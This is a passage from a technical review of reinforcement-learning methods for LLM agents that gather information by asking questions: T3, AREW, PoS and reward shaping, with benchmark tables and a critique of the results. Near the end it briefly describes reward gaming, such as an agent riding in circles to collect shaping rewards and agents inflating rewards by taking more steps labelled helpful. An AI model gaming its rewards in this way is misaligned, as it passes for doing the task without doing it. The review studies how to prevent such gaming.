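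Both slopes are positive, as the assumption requires, but the simpler formula can produce a positive slope by itself. For example, suppose a single preference weight has a true value of 1, the agent estimates it at 5, and the user confirms a preference that the agent already predicted. The formula treats the confirmation as a measurement of 1 and moves the estimate from 5 to 3, which reduces the squared distance from 16 to 4. An agent that sensibly leaves its estimate alone gets an "error" of 12. If the estimate is 9, the error is 48. The measured error is 75% of the squared distance in both cases, although all these estimates predict the same answers. The task's score ignores the length of the weight vector, so it would count them all as correct.

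The slopes also conflict with the paper's explanation of why models differ. Zou and colleagues suggest that smaller models have a larger m and therefore get trapped sooner, but the fitted slope was almost five times as large for the larger model. The two fits are hard to compare, though, because the cutoff was 10 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one.

The test of the credit theorem is harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues used a policy trained with PPO to generate rollouts with and without T3. They kept only the rollouts with a final reward of zero and averaged the advantages at each of the first 500 tokens. The averages were negative in both tasks, circuits and preference estimation, but less negative with T3. They became more negative when the limit on turns rose from 6 to 15.

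Failed rollouts should have negative average advantages whether or not the agent was ever trapped, because with γ = λ = 1 the advantage in a failed rollout is minus the estimated value. The circuit averages lie on a scale from −1.6 to −1.0, below the formula's minimum of −1, so the advantages were probably rescaled, as is common with PPO. The difference between the two conditions is more relevant than the negative sign, but T3 also changes which rollouts count as failures, because it stops some that would have succeeded later.

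*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that beliefs stall. Models gathered unreliable evidence about images to answer multiple-choice questions, and the researchers later asked each model for its probabilities at every step. With Qwen2.5-7B, the size of model used in most T3 experiments, the average belief in the correct answer rose only from 0.25 to about 0.32. In one of the two image collections, this model was more than 70% confident in some answer after the first piece of evidence in 46% of episodes, compared with 13% for the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. The larger model's average belief in the correct answer reached 0.44 in that collection and 0.57 in the other. The smaller model therefore made slow progress overall, although its average could hide some episodes that got worse.

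### T3: stopping the rollout

If training could cut the rollout at the moment the agent became trapped, it would drop all the later changes in value. In the example with values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a cut after the second answer would give the first question an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 instead of −0.5. This calculation needs to use the estimated value at the cut in place of the return from the missing steps. If the shortened rollout received a reward of zero instead, the advantage would still be −0.5.

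Nobody can observe when b(s\*) crosses the threshold, so T3 checks for a lack of progress that a program can detect. It cuts the rollout when a measure of progress stays at or below a minimum for k turns in a row. If the remaining candidates can be listed, are equally likely and still include the true one, −log b(s\*) is the logarithm of their number, so the program can check whether the list is getting shorter. The rules differ by task, and one covers a fifth task, film recommendation, in which the agent learns a user's preferences and then picks a film from a new list.

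| Task | T3 cuts the rollout when | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | The feedback |
| Circuit identification | The number of candidates has not fallen for 3 turns | The feedback and the candidate list |
| Situation puzzles | The judge has said "unknown" 5 times in a row | A judge that knows the true story |
| Preference estimation and film recommendation | The estimate has moved away from the true weights twice in a row | The true weights |

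The last rule therefore uses the true answer during training, and the situation-puzzle rule uses it indirectly through the judge. T3 is not active at test time, so the trained agent needs neither the true answer nor the judge.

An agent can also stall when its belief is correct. If it has identified both circuits but keeps testing them, it can't narrow the candidates any further, and T3 will cut its rollout after three turns. The agent wasn't trapped by a wrong belief, but the cut may still be useful because it teaches the agent to answer when it knows enough.

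The number-guessing rule can even cut the best possible question. In the configuration that leaves four candidates, a first guess of 1234 with three digits in place means that the hidden number is 5234, 1534, 1254 or 1235. If the agent guesses one of these and is wrong, the feedback is the same for the other three, so it has ruled out only its own guess. The guess 5241 contradicts the earlier feedback, but each of the four candidates would produce a different reply to it:

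| Hidden number | Digits of 5241 in place | Digits misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| 5234 | 2 | 1 |
| 1534 | 0 | 3 |
| 1254 | 1 | 3 |
| 1235 | 1 | 2 |

One such guess is enough to determine the answer, but T3 would treat it as a sign that the agent's beliefs have gone wrong. The rule does little harm in this game, because the agent has ten turns and no penalty for using them. It would be a bad rule if each question carried a large penalty.

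Zou and colleagues derive a condition that keeps the risk of a mistaken cut below a chosen level δ:

k (ρ − M − Δmin)² ≥ 2σ² log(1/δ)

In this formula, ρ is the least progress an untrapped agent makes per turn, M is the largest bias in the measure of progress, σ is the measure's random error, and Δmin is the smallest amount that counts as progress. With ρ = 0.5, M = Δmin = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, a window of six turns keeps the risk below 5%. The condition assumes that an untrapped agent makes progress on every turn, which is false when answers can be wrong. For example, a wrong "no" to "Is it A?" lowers b(A) from 0.4 to 0.07 even if the agent updates its beliefs exactly.

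### Results on five tasks

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps using each of three algorithms, with and without T3. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, except for situation puzzles, where they measure word overlap with the true story.

| Task | Untrained | PPO | PPO + T3 | GRPO | GRPO + T3 | GSPO | GSPO + T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 12.50 | 61.67 | 77.83 | 79.33 | 81.33 | 77.67 | 81.00 |
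| Situation puzzles | 19.46 | 28.77 | 36.85 | 36.46 | 39.45 | 36.63 | 36.96 |
| Number guessing | 20.94 | 91.62 | 93.98 | 61.26 | 91.36 | 96.07 | 99.74 |
| Preference estimation | 23.67 | 42.00 | 49.00 | 51.67 | 52.33 | 59.00 | 62.00 |
| Film recommendation | 27.67 | 24.33 | 38.00 | 12.00 | 32.67 | 14.67 | 55.67 |

T3 improved every score in the table, which is strong evidence that it helps. Some of the gains mean little by themselves, because a difference of two or three points can easily be due to chance with 100 to 382 test tasks per row.

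T3's gains were largest where ordinary training had gone badly. On number guessing, GRPO alone reached only 61% while the other two algorithms passed 90%, and adding T3 brought GRPO up to their level. On film recommendation, all three algorithms without T3 left the model worse than before training, although the paper states that reinforcement learning substantially improved on the untrained model throughout. Adding T3 to GSPO raised the score by 41 points, but because GSPO alone had lowered it, the result was 28 points above the untrained model. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 83.33 on this task with no special training.

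T3 also made training steadier. Rewards in the ordinary runs often improved and then collapsed, which happened much less with T3. With T3, rewards at first rose slightly more slowly per training step, but each step used fewer tokens. PPO with T3 reached a reward of 0.65 on circuits using about two thirds of the tokens that ordinary PPO needed.

#### Why it works with GRPO

The credit theorem can't explain the improvement with GRPO or GSPO, because neither has a value function and both give every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a cut rollout fails, its good early questions get the same negative advantage as its last bad one. GRPO's formula also gives each rollout the same total weight regardless of length, so cutting a failed rollout to a quarter of its length makes the penalty on each remaining token four times as large.

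A likelier explanation for number guessing is that T3 changes what the agent must do to earn a reward. Without T3, an agent can forget earlier feedback, make several impossible guesses, find the number by luck and still receive full reward. With T3, its first impossible guess ends the rollout before it has given an answer, presumably with no reward. Training then directly favours agents that remember the feedback. T3 still repairs belief tracking, but it does so by adding information about mistakes, which the final reward did not provide.

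This explanation can't be complete for every task. In situation puzzles, one version of T3 soon cut nearly all rollouts short, yet it produced one of the best scores. The agent probably couldn't have learned much if all those rollouts had earned no reward.

### Random cuts and other rules

To find out how much the choice of rule matters, Zou and colleagues varied the number of stalled turns and also tried cutting rollouts at random. These are the results with PPO:

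| When training cuts the rollout | Circuits | Preference estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61.67 | 42.00 |
| After 2 stalled turns | 69.17 | 49.00 |
| After 3 stalled turns | 77.83 | – |
| After 4 stalled turns | 79.33 | 44.33 |
| After 7 stalled turns | – | 42.00 |
| At random, 10% chance per turn | 69.00 | – |
| At random, 20% chance per turn | 57.50 | 43.33 |
| At random, 50% chance per turn | 13.17 | 44.67 |
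| At random, 80% chance per turn | – | 39.00 |

On circuits, randomly cutting rollouts with a 10% chance per turn gave almost half the improvement of the three-turn rule. Zou and colleagues see this as a sign of how harmful long useless tails are. But random cuts also reward speed. If a cut rollout earns nothing, a 10% chance per turn affects the expected reward like a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, whereas ordinary PPO ran with no discount. Training with such a discount would show whether the agent simply needed an incentive to finish sooner. With a 50% chance per turn, an agent that needs five questions keeps only 3% of its expected reward, and the score on circuits was close to the untrained model's.

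The remaining improvement on circuits, from 69% to 78% or 79%, suggests that the timing of the cut matters. The evidence from preference estimation is weaker. Random cuts at 50% and 80% stopped about as many rollouts as the two-turn rule and scored lower, but the better of the two was only about four points behind. On situation puzzles, a five-turn window worked best, and a nine-turn window was hardly better than no cuts.

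Rules without access to the true answer can work just as well. For situation puzzles, one rule cuts the rollout when a separate language model rates a question as too similar to an earlier one. It scored 39.44, against 39.45 for the rule that relies on the judge. For preference estimation, Zou and colleagues tried cutting the rollout when the agent's estimate had almost stopped changing. With three different thresholds, this rule scored 44.33, 50.67 and 49.00, compared with 49.00 for the rule that uses the true weights. It cuts the rollout whether the agent is stuck or has found the right answer, but the agent has little reason to keep asking in either case.

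They also tried an adaptive threshold, recalculated from recent rollouts every six steps during training. One setting reached 60.33, far above everything else tried with PPO on this task. The settings on either side scored 44.33 and 43.67, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Other models and harder tests

T3 helped the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only a little, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones much more. It also did little for Llama-3.1-8B, but it worked very well on a version of that model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This suggests that an agent needs some skill at tracking beliefs before T3 can help it.

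Stalling does not rise or fall steadily with model size. On preference estimation with ten films to compare, T3's rule would cut short 42% of rollouts for the 3-billion-parameter model, 51% for the 7-billion, 23% for the 14-billion and 38% for the 32-billion. All four models stalled more often with 30 films, perhaps because a longer list allows more redundant comparisons.

Agents trained with T3 kept their lead on problems unlike those in training, but the lead shrank as the problems got harder. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on two hidden circuits with ten candidates each:

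| Circuit test | PPO | PPO + T3 |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 67.8 | 86.3 |
| 20 candidates | 48.2 | 55.8 |
| 30 candidates | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| 3 hidden circuits | 60.3 | 75.3 |
| 4 hidden circuits | 42.7 | 49.3 |

On preference estimation, the lead ranged from 4 to 13 points as the number of films varied between 5 and 30, with no steady decline. All these tests change the size or mix of a familiar puzzle, but not the kind of question the agent has to ask, and none introduces an answerer that makes mistakes.

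### Recovering during the episode

Cutting a rollout is possible only in training. A deployed agent that stalls has to recover because a user is still waiting. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for this called PoS, which requires no training. The agent keeps a written record of the current situation and what it still needs to find out and do. A checker tests each change to the record against the evidence before the agent accepts it.

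PoS treats the agent as trapped when the same needs stay unmet over several turns while the agent makes no progress or keeps returning to the same situation. It then restricts the next action. An agent that is repeating itself may not repeat the failed step, one that is stuck in a loop must leave it, and one that has drifted off task must return to the current need. If the unmet need is a missing fact, the next action must also look for evidence that separates the remaining explanations. A router agent that had asked "Is it A?" four times would have to ask something else.

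Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three language models on four benchmarks, two of practical tasks and two of diagnosis, and it had the best overall score on every benchmark with every model. The largest relative improvement over the best competing method was 38%, on a diagnosis benchmark called RCA-100. Removing either the checker or the recovery step made the results worse. An outside prompt can therefore often help a stalled agent make progress again. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns an agent whose way of updating its belief stays the same.

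In diagnosis tasks, PoS counts any large enough change in the agent's confidence as progress, whatever the direction. If the router agent asks "Is it A?" and gets a false no, a third of its belief moves away from the true cause, and PoS would record the turn as productive.

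## When weak questions and weak belief tracking hold each other back

Suppose the router agent asks one question, ignores the answer and always names A. It succeeds 40% of the time whatever it asks. Every question therefore has an advantage of zero, and training has no reason to favour "B or C?" over "D?". An agent that uses the answer correctly does better with either question, but by different amounts:

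| Question | Success if the agent ignores the answer | Success if it uses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "B or C?" | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| "D?" | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Asking "B or C?" instead of "D?" raises an agent's success rate by 0.18 if it uses the answer, but makes no difference if it ignores the answer. Using the answer adds 0.23 after "B or C?" but only 0.05 after "D?", so an agent that asks poor questions gains little by learning to use the answers. Zou and colleagues call the resulting training failure *information self-locking* in their ICML 2026 paper.

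Most agents fall between these extremes. If the router agent uses the answer in one rollout in ten and otherwise names A, the difference between the two questions shrinks from 0.18 to 0.018. Because rewards are noisy, this weak belief tracking raises the number of rollouts a learner would need to detect the difference (at two standard errors) from about 60 per question to about 6,000.

### Two parts of one gradient

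Written separately, the policy gradient's terms for questions and for belief revisions are

g_Q = E[ Σₜ A_Q(bₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π_Q(aₜ | bₜ) ]

g_U = E[ Σₜ A_U(cₜ, bₜ) ∇ log π_U(bₜ | cₜ) ]

Here π_Q is the agent's rule for choosing questions, π_U is its rule for revising its belief, and cₜ contains the previous belief, question and answer. Each advantage compares one decision with what the agent usually does at that point, assuming it follows its usual rules for the rest of the episode. If the router agent picks "B or C?" and "D?" equally often and always uses the answer, A_Q is +0.09 for the first question and −0.09 for the second. If it uses the answer one time in ten, these values shrink to +0.009 and −0.009.

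The two parts change the same network, so an update that improves the questions can also affect belief tracking. In the experiments, the agent alternates between asking a question and, after the answer, writing a number between 0 and 1 for each hypothesis or preference weight. Each number starts at 0.5. The researchers can measure these numbers, but the numbers may not match whatever determines the agent's next question.

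### Measuring each ability

The theory measures the quality of the questions, I, as the expected total rise in b(s\*) when the agent's rule chooses the questions but an exact Bayesian reasoner updates the belief. The measure of belief tracking, C, uses the agent's own belief and adds up every rise in b(s\*) while ignoring every fall. An agent whose b(A) goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and back twice therefore scores 0.4 without making any progress.

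Since nobody can calculate these quantities for a language model in conversation, Zou and colleagues use simpler substitutes. In their version of preference estimation, the agent chooses two or three film attributes and a pair of films, and the user compares the films on those attributes alone. A question counts as informative if each film beats the other on at least one chosen attribute. If one film has better humour and a better soundtrack, any user who values these attributes will prefer it, so the answer reveals nothing. The rule counts a trade-off as informative even when earlier answers have settled it. They measure belief tracking as the change in cosine similarity between the agent's estimate of the user's attribute weights and the true weights.

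In MediQ, questions are measured by the number of new clinical facts in the reply, whether or not those facts help separate the hypotheses. Belief tracking is measured by the change in the gap between the correct hypothesis's score and the highest score of a wrong one.

### What training changed and what it did not

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on both tasks. The reward rose, but belief tracking improved only a little, and the questions stayed poor or got worse. In the three-attribute version of preference estimation, only about 5% of the trained agent's questions involved a trade-off, and on average its estimate moved slightly away from the truth each turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* describes a similar pattern in other agent tasks, where training mainly made agents better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors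 but did not consistently improve single steps.

Zou and colleagues tested whether poor belief tracking was hiding the value of good questions. They kept the sequences of questions and answers fixed and changed only what updated the agent's belief, which was either the agent itself or a replacement (a hand-written rule or a stronger reasoning model). With the replacement, better questions were followed by higher rewards much more reliably. The agent had therefore failed to use useful information in the answers, and training on its own results gave its good questions little credit.

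The reverse effect is harder to isolate. In the MediQ test described earlier, replacing every patient reply with "Unknown" lowered the untrained agent's accuracy by 10.75 points (from 41.25% to 30.50%) and the trained agent's by only 5.5 (from 61.00% to 55.50%). Training raised accuracy by 25 points without useful replies and by 19.75 points with the real ones, so none of the improvement required better use of the patient's replies.

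It is unclear which training run produced these figures. The paper's main results give 50.50% for Qwen after ordinary PPO, well below the 61.00% here and also below the 55.50% without any useful answers. The test shows that one trained agent relied less on the patient, but it doesn't show how common this is.

#### Similar failures in search agents

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, found related problems in agents that use a search engine to answer factual questions. They rewarded the agents only for an exactly correct final answer. In 23.4% of its rollouts, a 3-billion-parameter agent skipped the search, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one. It answered correctly in 19.8% of these rollouts and in 52.0% of the others. Harder questions could cause both bad searches and wrong answers, so the bad searches may not explain the whole difference.

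To remedy this, they trained the agent to find better evidence, first rewarding it for retrieving text that contained the correct answer and only afterwards for giving that answer. The share of rollouts with faulty searches fell to 7.0%, and final accuracy was 8.0% higher than with the usual reward. Training in two stages also worked better than rewarding both goals at once. An agent that already finds the evidence has more to gain from learning to use it, as in the router table.

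### A bound on improvement

The theorem in Zou and colleagues concerns agents with low values of both I and C. For a small training step of size η, it limits how much each can rise:

rise in I ≤ η α C

rise in C ≤ η (β₁ I + β₂ C)

The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the agent and the task, and both limits also include a remainder that shrinks faster than η. In the first line, the current belief tracking limits how fast questions can improve. Belief tracking can improve through better evidence or better use of the same evidence, so its limit has two terms.

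Suppose ηα is 0.01, ηβ₁ and ηβ₂ are both 0.005, and I and C both start at 0.001. Leaving out the remainder, I can rise by 0.01 × 0.001, and C by 0.005 × 0.002, which is 1% of its current value in each case. The following step can again add 1%. If the agent always improves as fast as the bound allows, this is how long it takes to reach 0.1:

| Starting value of I and C | Value after 200 steps | Steps needed to reach 0.1 |
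|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.073 | 232 |
| 0.001 | 0.0073 | 463 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00073 | 695 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

Growth is exponential but starts from a very small value. Each tenfold reduction in that value adds about 231 steps to the delay, more than the 200 steps of a PPO run in these experiments. If only one ability starts at zero, the other can still raise it, so the bound describes a permanent lock only when both start at zero. Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent in this state is unlikely to recover without help. That may be true within a normal training budget, but the theorem guarantees only a delay, whose length depends on constants that are unknown for a real language model.

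Growth from a low start is also slow because training can reinforce only the questions the agent samples. An agent that asks a good question in one rollout in a thousand will be slow to learn it even with perfect belief tracking. The stronger-updater experiment is therefore better evidence for the coupling than slow improvement alone.

#### What the assumptions leave out

The proof assumes that a question always gets the same answer in a given state, which excludes the router's random errors. It also assumes that the choice of question does not affect how much the agent damages its belief, but real agents may find some answers more confusing than others. When the agent in the earlier router example lost track in 70% of the rollouts where it asked "B or C?", asking had a negative advantage. Training would then push the agent towards fewer or safer questions, which could explain why question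 quality sometimes fell. The theorem does not account for this decline because it only limits improvement.

One step of the proof also drops the agent's initial belief in the truth, although that belief can affect the gradient. Suppose an agent starts with b(A) = 0.4, asks only useless questions, and in half its rollouts wrongly lowers b(A) to 0. I and C are both zero, so the bound on the belief-tracking gradient is also zero. But if the reward rises with the final belief, keeping the original belief earns more reward than discarding it, and training can teach the agent to keep it. The agent would then stick to its initial belief more often without having learned anything more about the truth. The trained MediQ agent did keep its first judgement more often than the untrained one.

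### AREW: small corrections to the advantage

The remedy, AREW, labels each question and each belief update +1 for helpful, −1 for unhelpful or 0 for neither. It then changes the advantage at step t:

Âₜ = Aₜ + λuₜ

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. In a rollout with P helpful steps (labelled +1) and N unhelpful steps (labelled −1), uₜ is 1/P for each helpful step, −1/N for each unhelpful step and 0 for the rest, so the corrections sum to zero.

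Suppose a failed rollout contains three helpful questions and one unhelpful one, each with an advantage of −0.5. With λ = 0.3, the helpful questions get −0.4 and the unhelpful one gets −0.8. Training still discourages all four, but it discourages the unhelpful question twice as much as each helpful one. In a successful rollout, the same correction gives the helpful questions more credit than the unhelpful one. When the agent uses answers so little that the original advantages average out to almost nothing, these corrections can supply most of the signal.

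AREW does not change the final reward or the value function's target, and it keeps the whole rollout, whereas the T3 method of Zou and colleagues cuts stalled rollouts short. However, AREW has no effect on rollouts that don't contain both +1 and −1 labels. If an agent asks ten questions and each has a 5% chance of being informative, about 40% of its rollouts contain at least one informative question. If a rollout contains exactly one, that question gets the full +λ and the other nine share the −λ, so AREW strongly reinforces rare informative questions.

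#### Where the labels come from

Some labels depend only on the question or the reply, while others compare the agent's belief with the true answer:

| Task | A question gets +1 if | A belief update gets +1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation | The comparison involves a trade-off | The estimate moves closer to the true weights |
| MediQ, useful reply | It is not a repeat | The belief changes at least as much as it would after "Unknown" |
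| MediQ, "Unknown" | Never | The correct hypothesis's lead stays the same |
| FloDial, "yes" or "no" | The reply is "yes" | The score of the true fault rises |
| FloDial, "Unknown" | Never | The belief stays the same |

The question labels don't require the true answer, although in FloDial and MediQ they rely on a simulated user who has the case information. The belief labels in preference estimation require the true weights. In FloDial, they require the true fault after a "yes" or "no", and in MediQ they require the correct hypothesis only after an "Unknown". AREW uses these labels only in training, so a deployed agent needs neither them nor the true answer.

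Some of the rules are crude. In FloDial, a question that gets a "no" scores 0, although ruling out a fault can be as useful as confirming one. For the router, such a rule would favour "A or B?", which gets a "yes" 66% of the time, over the more informative "B or C?" (50%). The MediQ rule for useful replies measures how far the belief moves but not whether it moves in the right direction. A label based on the true answer can also penalise correct reasoning when the answerer makes a mistake. After a false "no" to "Is it A?", an exact reasoner lowers b(A) and would get −1.

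#### Why imperfect labels can work

Zou and colleagues calculate how much AREW improves the questions beyond ordinary training in one small step:

extra rise in I ≈ η W (2 × Acc − 1)

W is positive and measures how much the labelled steps matter overall. Acc is the labels' accuracy, weighted towards the steps with the most effect. At an accuracy of 1, the labels give their full benefit, and at 0.7 they give 40% of it. At 0.5, the effects of correct and incorrect labels cancel out, and below 0.5, AREW makes the questions worse.

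Labels can be right on most steps and still do harm if they are wrong on a heavily weighted one. For example, if one step carries 60% of the weight and four others carry 10% each, labels that are wrong only on the first are right 80% of the time but have a weighted accuracy of 0.4. The calculation also ignores interactions between steps, although changing the probability of one question in a neural network usually changes the probabilities of others.

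### Results with Qwen and Llama

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with PPO alone, with PPO plus question labels, and with PPO plus both kinds of label. In "focused" preference estimation, the agent picks two or three attributes for each comparison. In the "full" version, the user considers all six or eight attributes.

| Task | Qwen, PPO | Qwen, question labels | Qwen, both | Llama, PPO | Llama, question labels | Llama, both |
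|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused preferences, 2 attributes | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 | 27.33 | 49.00 | 54.67 |
| Focused preferences, 3 attributes | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| Full preferences, 8 attributes | 30.52 | 39.62 | 47.89 | 55.21 | 55.61 | 61.28 |
| Full preferences, 6 attributes | 32.03 | 42.10 | 44.47 | 6.00 | 56.91 | 54.65 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
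| FloDial, easy | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 41.67 | 44.33 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 42.00 | 49.00 |

AREW improved every score, but the gains varied widely. On the three-attribute task, Qwen's score rose from 18.33% to 80.33%. On the easy FloDial tasks, Qwen gained 3.7 points with both kinds of label, less than with question labels alone. Llama gained 0.4 points from question labels on the eight-attribute task. On MediQ, the gains were 7 to 11 points, and all the trained agents scored below the untrained reasoning model o4-mini (74.67%).

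The focused preference task also has a low bar for success. The agent succeeds if its final estimate's cosine similarity to the user's true preferences is more than 0.03 higher than that of a guess of 0.5 for every attribute. That guess already has a similarity of about 0.87 to a typical vector whose weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 80.33% success rate therefore shows that the agent usually learned something about the user, but not that it recovered the user's preferences accurately.

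The results with question labels alone are the most informative about self-locking, because these labels do not reveal the true answer. They raised Llama's score on the three-attribute task from 11% to 73%, so better questions were nearly enough for that model. Qwen reached only 32% with question labels alone, and 80% when belief labels were added. Zou and colleagues also found that question labels alone improved their measure of belief tracking, as the proposed coupling predicts. The further gains from belief labels are harder to interpret, because most of those labels indicate at each turn whether the learner is getting closer to the truth, which is information that ordinary PPO does not use.

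AREW's labels closely resemble the measures of question quality and belief tracking, so those measures could rise partly because the agent was trained on something so similar to them. Zou and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 grade the conversations independently. On the three-attribute task, GPT-5's score for questions rose from 0.18 to 0.67 and its score for belief tracking from 0.24 to 0.46. In MediQ, the agent learned to elicit many more new facts, which raised the original question measure from 0.22 to 0.54, but GPT-5's score for its questions rose only from 0.28 to 0.34.

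AREW also helped agents trained with GRPO and GSPO, which compare several rollouts of the same task, so such comparisons do not prevent self-locking. With PPO, the strength of the correction, λ, needed tuning. The agent improved slowly when λ was too small. When λ was too large, it improved quickly at first, but its performance often collapsed later.

### Noisy labels

To test how accurate the labels must be, Zou and colleagues reversed each one at random with a fixed probability. According to their formula, reversing 10% of the labels should leave 80% of the benefit, and reversing half should leave none. These are the scores for Qwen:

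| Labels reversed | Benefit left, by the formula | Preferences, 3 attributes | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 60% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 40% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 20% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary PPO | – | 18.3 | 21.3 |

Zou and colleagues describe the decline as gradual, but the preference scores go up and down. Reversing 10% of the labels halved the score, while reversing 20% lowered it much less. Training with labels no better than coin tosses still beat ordinary PPO by 12 points. The simplest explanation is that results vary a lot from run to run, in which case differences of 10 or 20 points on this task mean little. The rise to 80.3 is too large to explain this way, particularly as Llama made a similar gain. The FloDial scores are steadier but cover a much narrower range.

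The direction of the errors also matters. When Zou and colleagues kept only the last 40% of the labels, replacing the rest with +1 did more harm than replacing them with −1. Wrong +1 labels are also the main danger if a developer adds the labels to the reward instead of the advantage. The agent can then increase its reward by taking more steps labelled +1, whether or not they help it find the answer, and the value function has to predict the labels as well as the result. AREW divides a fixed correction among the helpful steps, so more helpful steps do not increase the total.

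With accurate labels, added rewards (73.7%) and AREW (80.3%) scored close to each other on the three-attribute task. With 20% of the labels reversed, added rewards scored 32.3% and AREW 65.0%. But on the hard FloDial tasks, AREW never led by more than three points, so its advantage over ordinary step rewards is well supported only for preference estimation.

### Customer service in τ²-bench

Questions are easier to separate from actions in puzzles and diagnosis than in most jobs. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the agent can question the customer, ask the customer to try a repair, or use its own software tools. The theory treats all three as actions that may bring new information, so AREW can label a tool call in the same way as a question. On this view, the drift towards leaving the work to the customer under ordinary PPO, described earlier, is another kind of low-information habit.

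Labelling single steps in such tasks seems to conflict with *Coverage, Not Targeting*, which found that spreading credit evenly over the turns of tool-using tasks worked better than concentrating it where progress occurred. This was true even though the concentrated version used extra information about which turn had changed the database. But a question that identifies the customer's problem would get no credit under that version because it doesn't change the database, although it may make the later repair possible. AREW's question labels are designed to reward such steps. *Coverage, Not Targeting* also treats telecom as a contrast to its main tasks because telecom allows partial progress, so single-step labels may be more useful there.

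### Knowing when to answer

An agent can also fail by answering too soon, even if it asks good questions and understands the replies. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, using visual tasks such as lifting cups to find a hidden object. Across three models and three benchmarks, training on the final reward alone lowered average performance by 5.1 percentage points with PPO and 1.0 with GRPO.

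Their own method rewards the agent for continuing while the evidence allows several answers and for answering once it allows only one. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average. After training, the agent's steps were about as informative as before, and its stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate. It improved mainly because it no longer answered while its stated belief still listed several possibilities. When the researchers rewarded only the accuracy of the stated belief, a 4-billion-parameter model did not improve on the training games and did worse on the other two benchmarks.

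The agent's failure to act on its belief would produce some of the same symptoms as self-locking, though it is a different problem. If the agent guessed before using what it had learned from good questions or accurate beliefs, reward training would give them little credit. The proxies that Zou and colleagues use would not detect this cause, because they measure the quality of each question and update but not whether the agent stops at the right time.

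## Rewarding changes in belief during the episode

AREW, described in the previous section, labels each step as helpful or unhelpful. Other methods measure how much a step helped. After every answer, they reward the agent for the change in b(s\*), the probability assigned to the true state.

In the earlier router example, the true cause was A. The agent asked "A or B?" and heard yes, then asked "A?", heard a false no and named the wrong cause. GRPO gave both questions the same negative advantage. But the exact belief in A rose from 0.4 to 0.545 after the first question, then fell to 0.118 after the second, so log b(A) changed by +0.31 and then −1.53 (natural logarithms). Rewarding these changes still penalises "A?", a sensible question that got an unlucky answer, but it no longer penalises "A or B?" for that answer.

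Such luck averages out. If the belief is exact, the average change in log b(s\*) after a question equals the question's information gain, measured in nats instead of bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). The gain is 0.37 nats for "B or C?" and 0.15 for "D?". A learner needs about 60 rollouts per question to detect this difference, whether or not the agent uses the answers. If the agent used the answer in only one rollout in ten, a learner using the final reward instead would need the 6,000 mentioned in the previous section.

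This advantage depends on whose belief the training program scores. If an agent ignores answers, its own belief never changes, so a reward based on that belief is zero for every question. Of the methods below, ΔBelief-RL scores the agent's own belief, ECHO scores a belief that a program computes, and CIGAsk scores the belief of a frozen model.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

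An agent may learn to collect extra rewards instead of doing its task. For example, an agent that earned rewards for moving a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and gives each move from state s to state s′ the extra reward

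F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that such rewards never change which policy is best, and that no other form guarantees this for every task. The intuition, with no discount (γ = 1), is that the extra rewards around any cycle must add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going round it (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

For an agent that asks questions, the potential can be log b(s\*). With γ = 1, the rewards for T answers add up to

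Σₜ [log bₜ(s\*) − log bₜ₋₁(s\*)] = log b_T(s\*) − log b₀(s\*)

The intermediate beliefs cancel, leaving only the total change. The agent's actions affect the final belief but not the starting belief, b₀. To leave the best policy unchanged, the potential must therefore have a fixed value, such as 0, once the episode is over. If that value is 0, the final diagnosis earns an extra −log b_T(s\*), whether it is right or wrong.

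Suppose the cause is A. An agent that names a cause immediately earns −log 0.4, or 0.916, in extra reward. An agent that first asks "A?" and hears yes earns 0.762 for the answer and 0.154 for the diagnosis, also 0.916 in total. The second agent receives some of the extra reward before its diagnosis, but neither agent gains an advantage overall.

The methods below leave out this last term, so the total depends on the final belief and can encourage too many questions. For example, the extra "B?" question had no value once the router agent's belief in B reached 0.91, but it would still earn 0.13 nats on average, more than the penalty of 0.1 per question. If the designer multiplies the extra reward by 0.1, it falls below the penalty and the agent should stop.

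If the final shaping reward is included, shaping would have no effect on ordinary GRPO. GRPO compares the total rewards of rollouts that share a hidden state, and shaping adds the same amount to each total, so subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can help only if the learner assigns credit separately to each turn, which is why the new methods change the advantage calculation as well as the reward.

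### What happens when falls in belief count as zero

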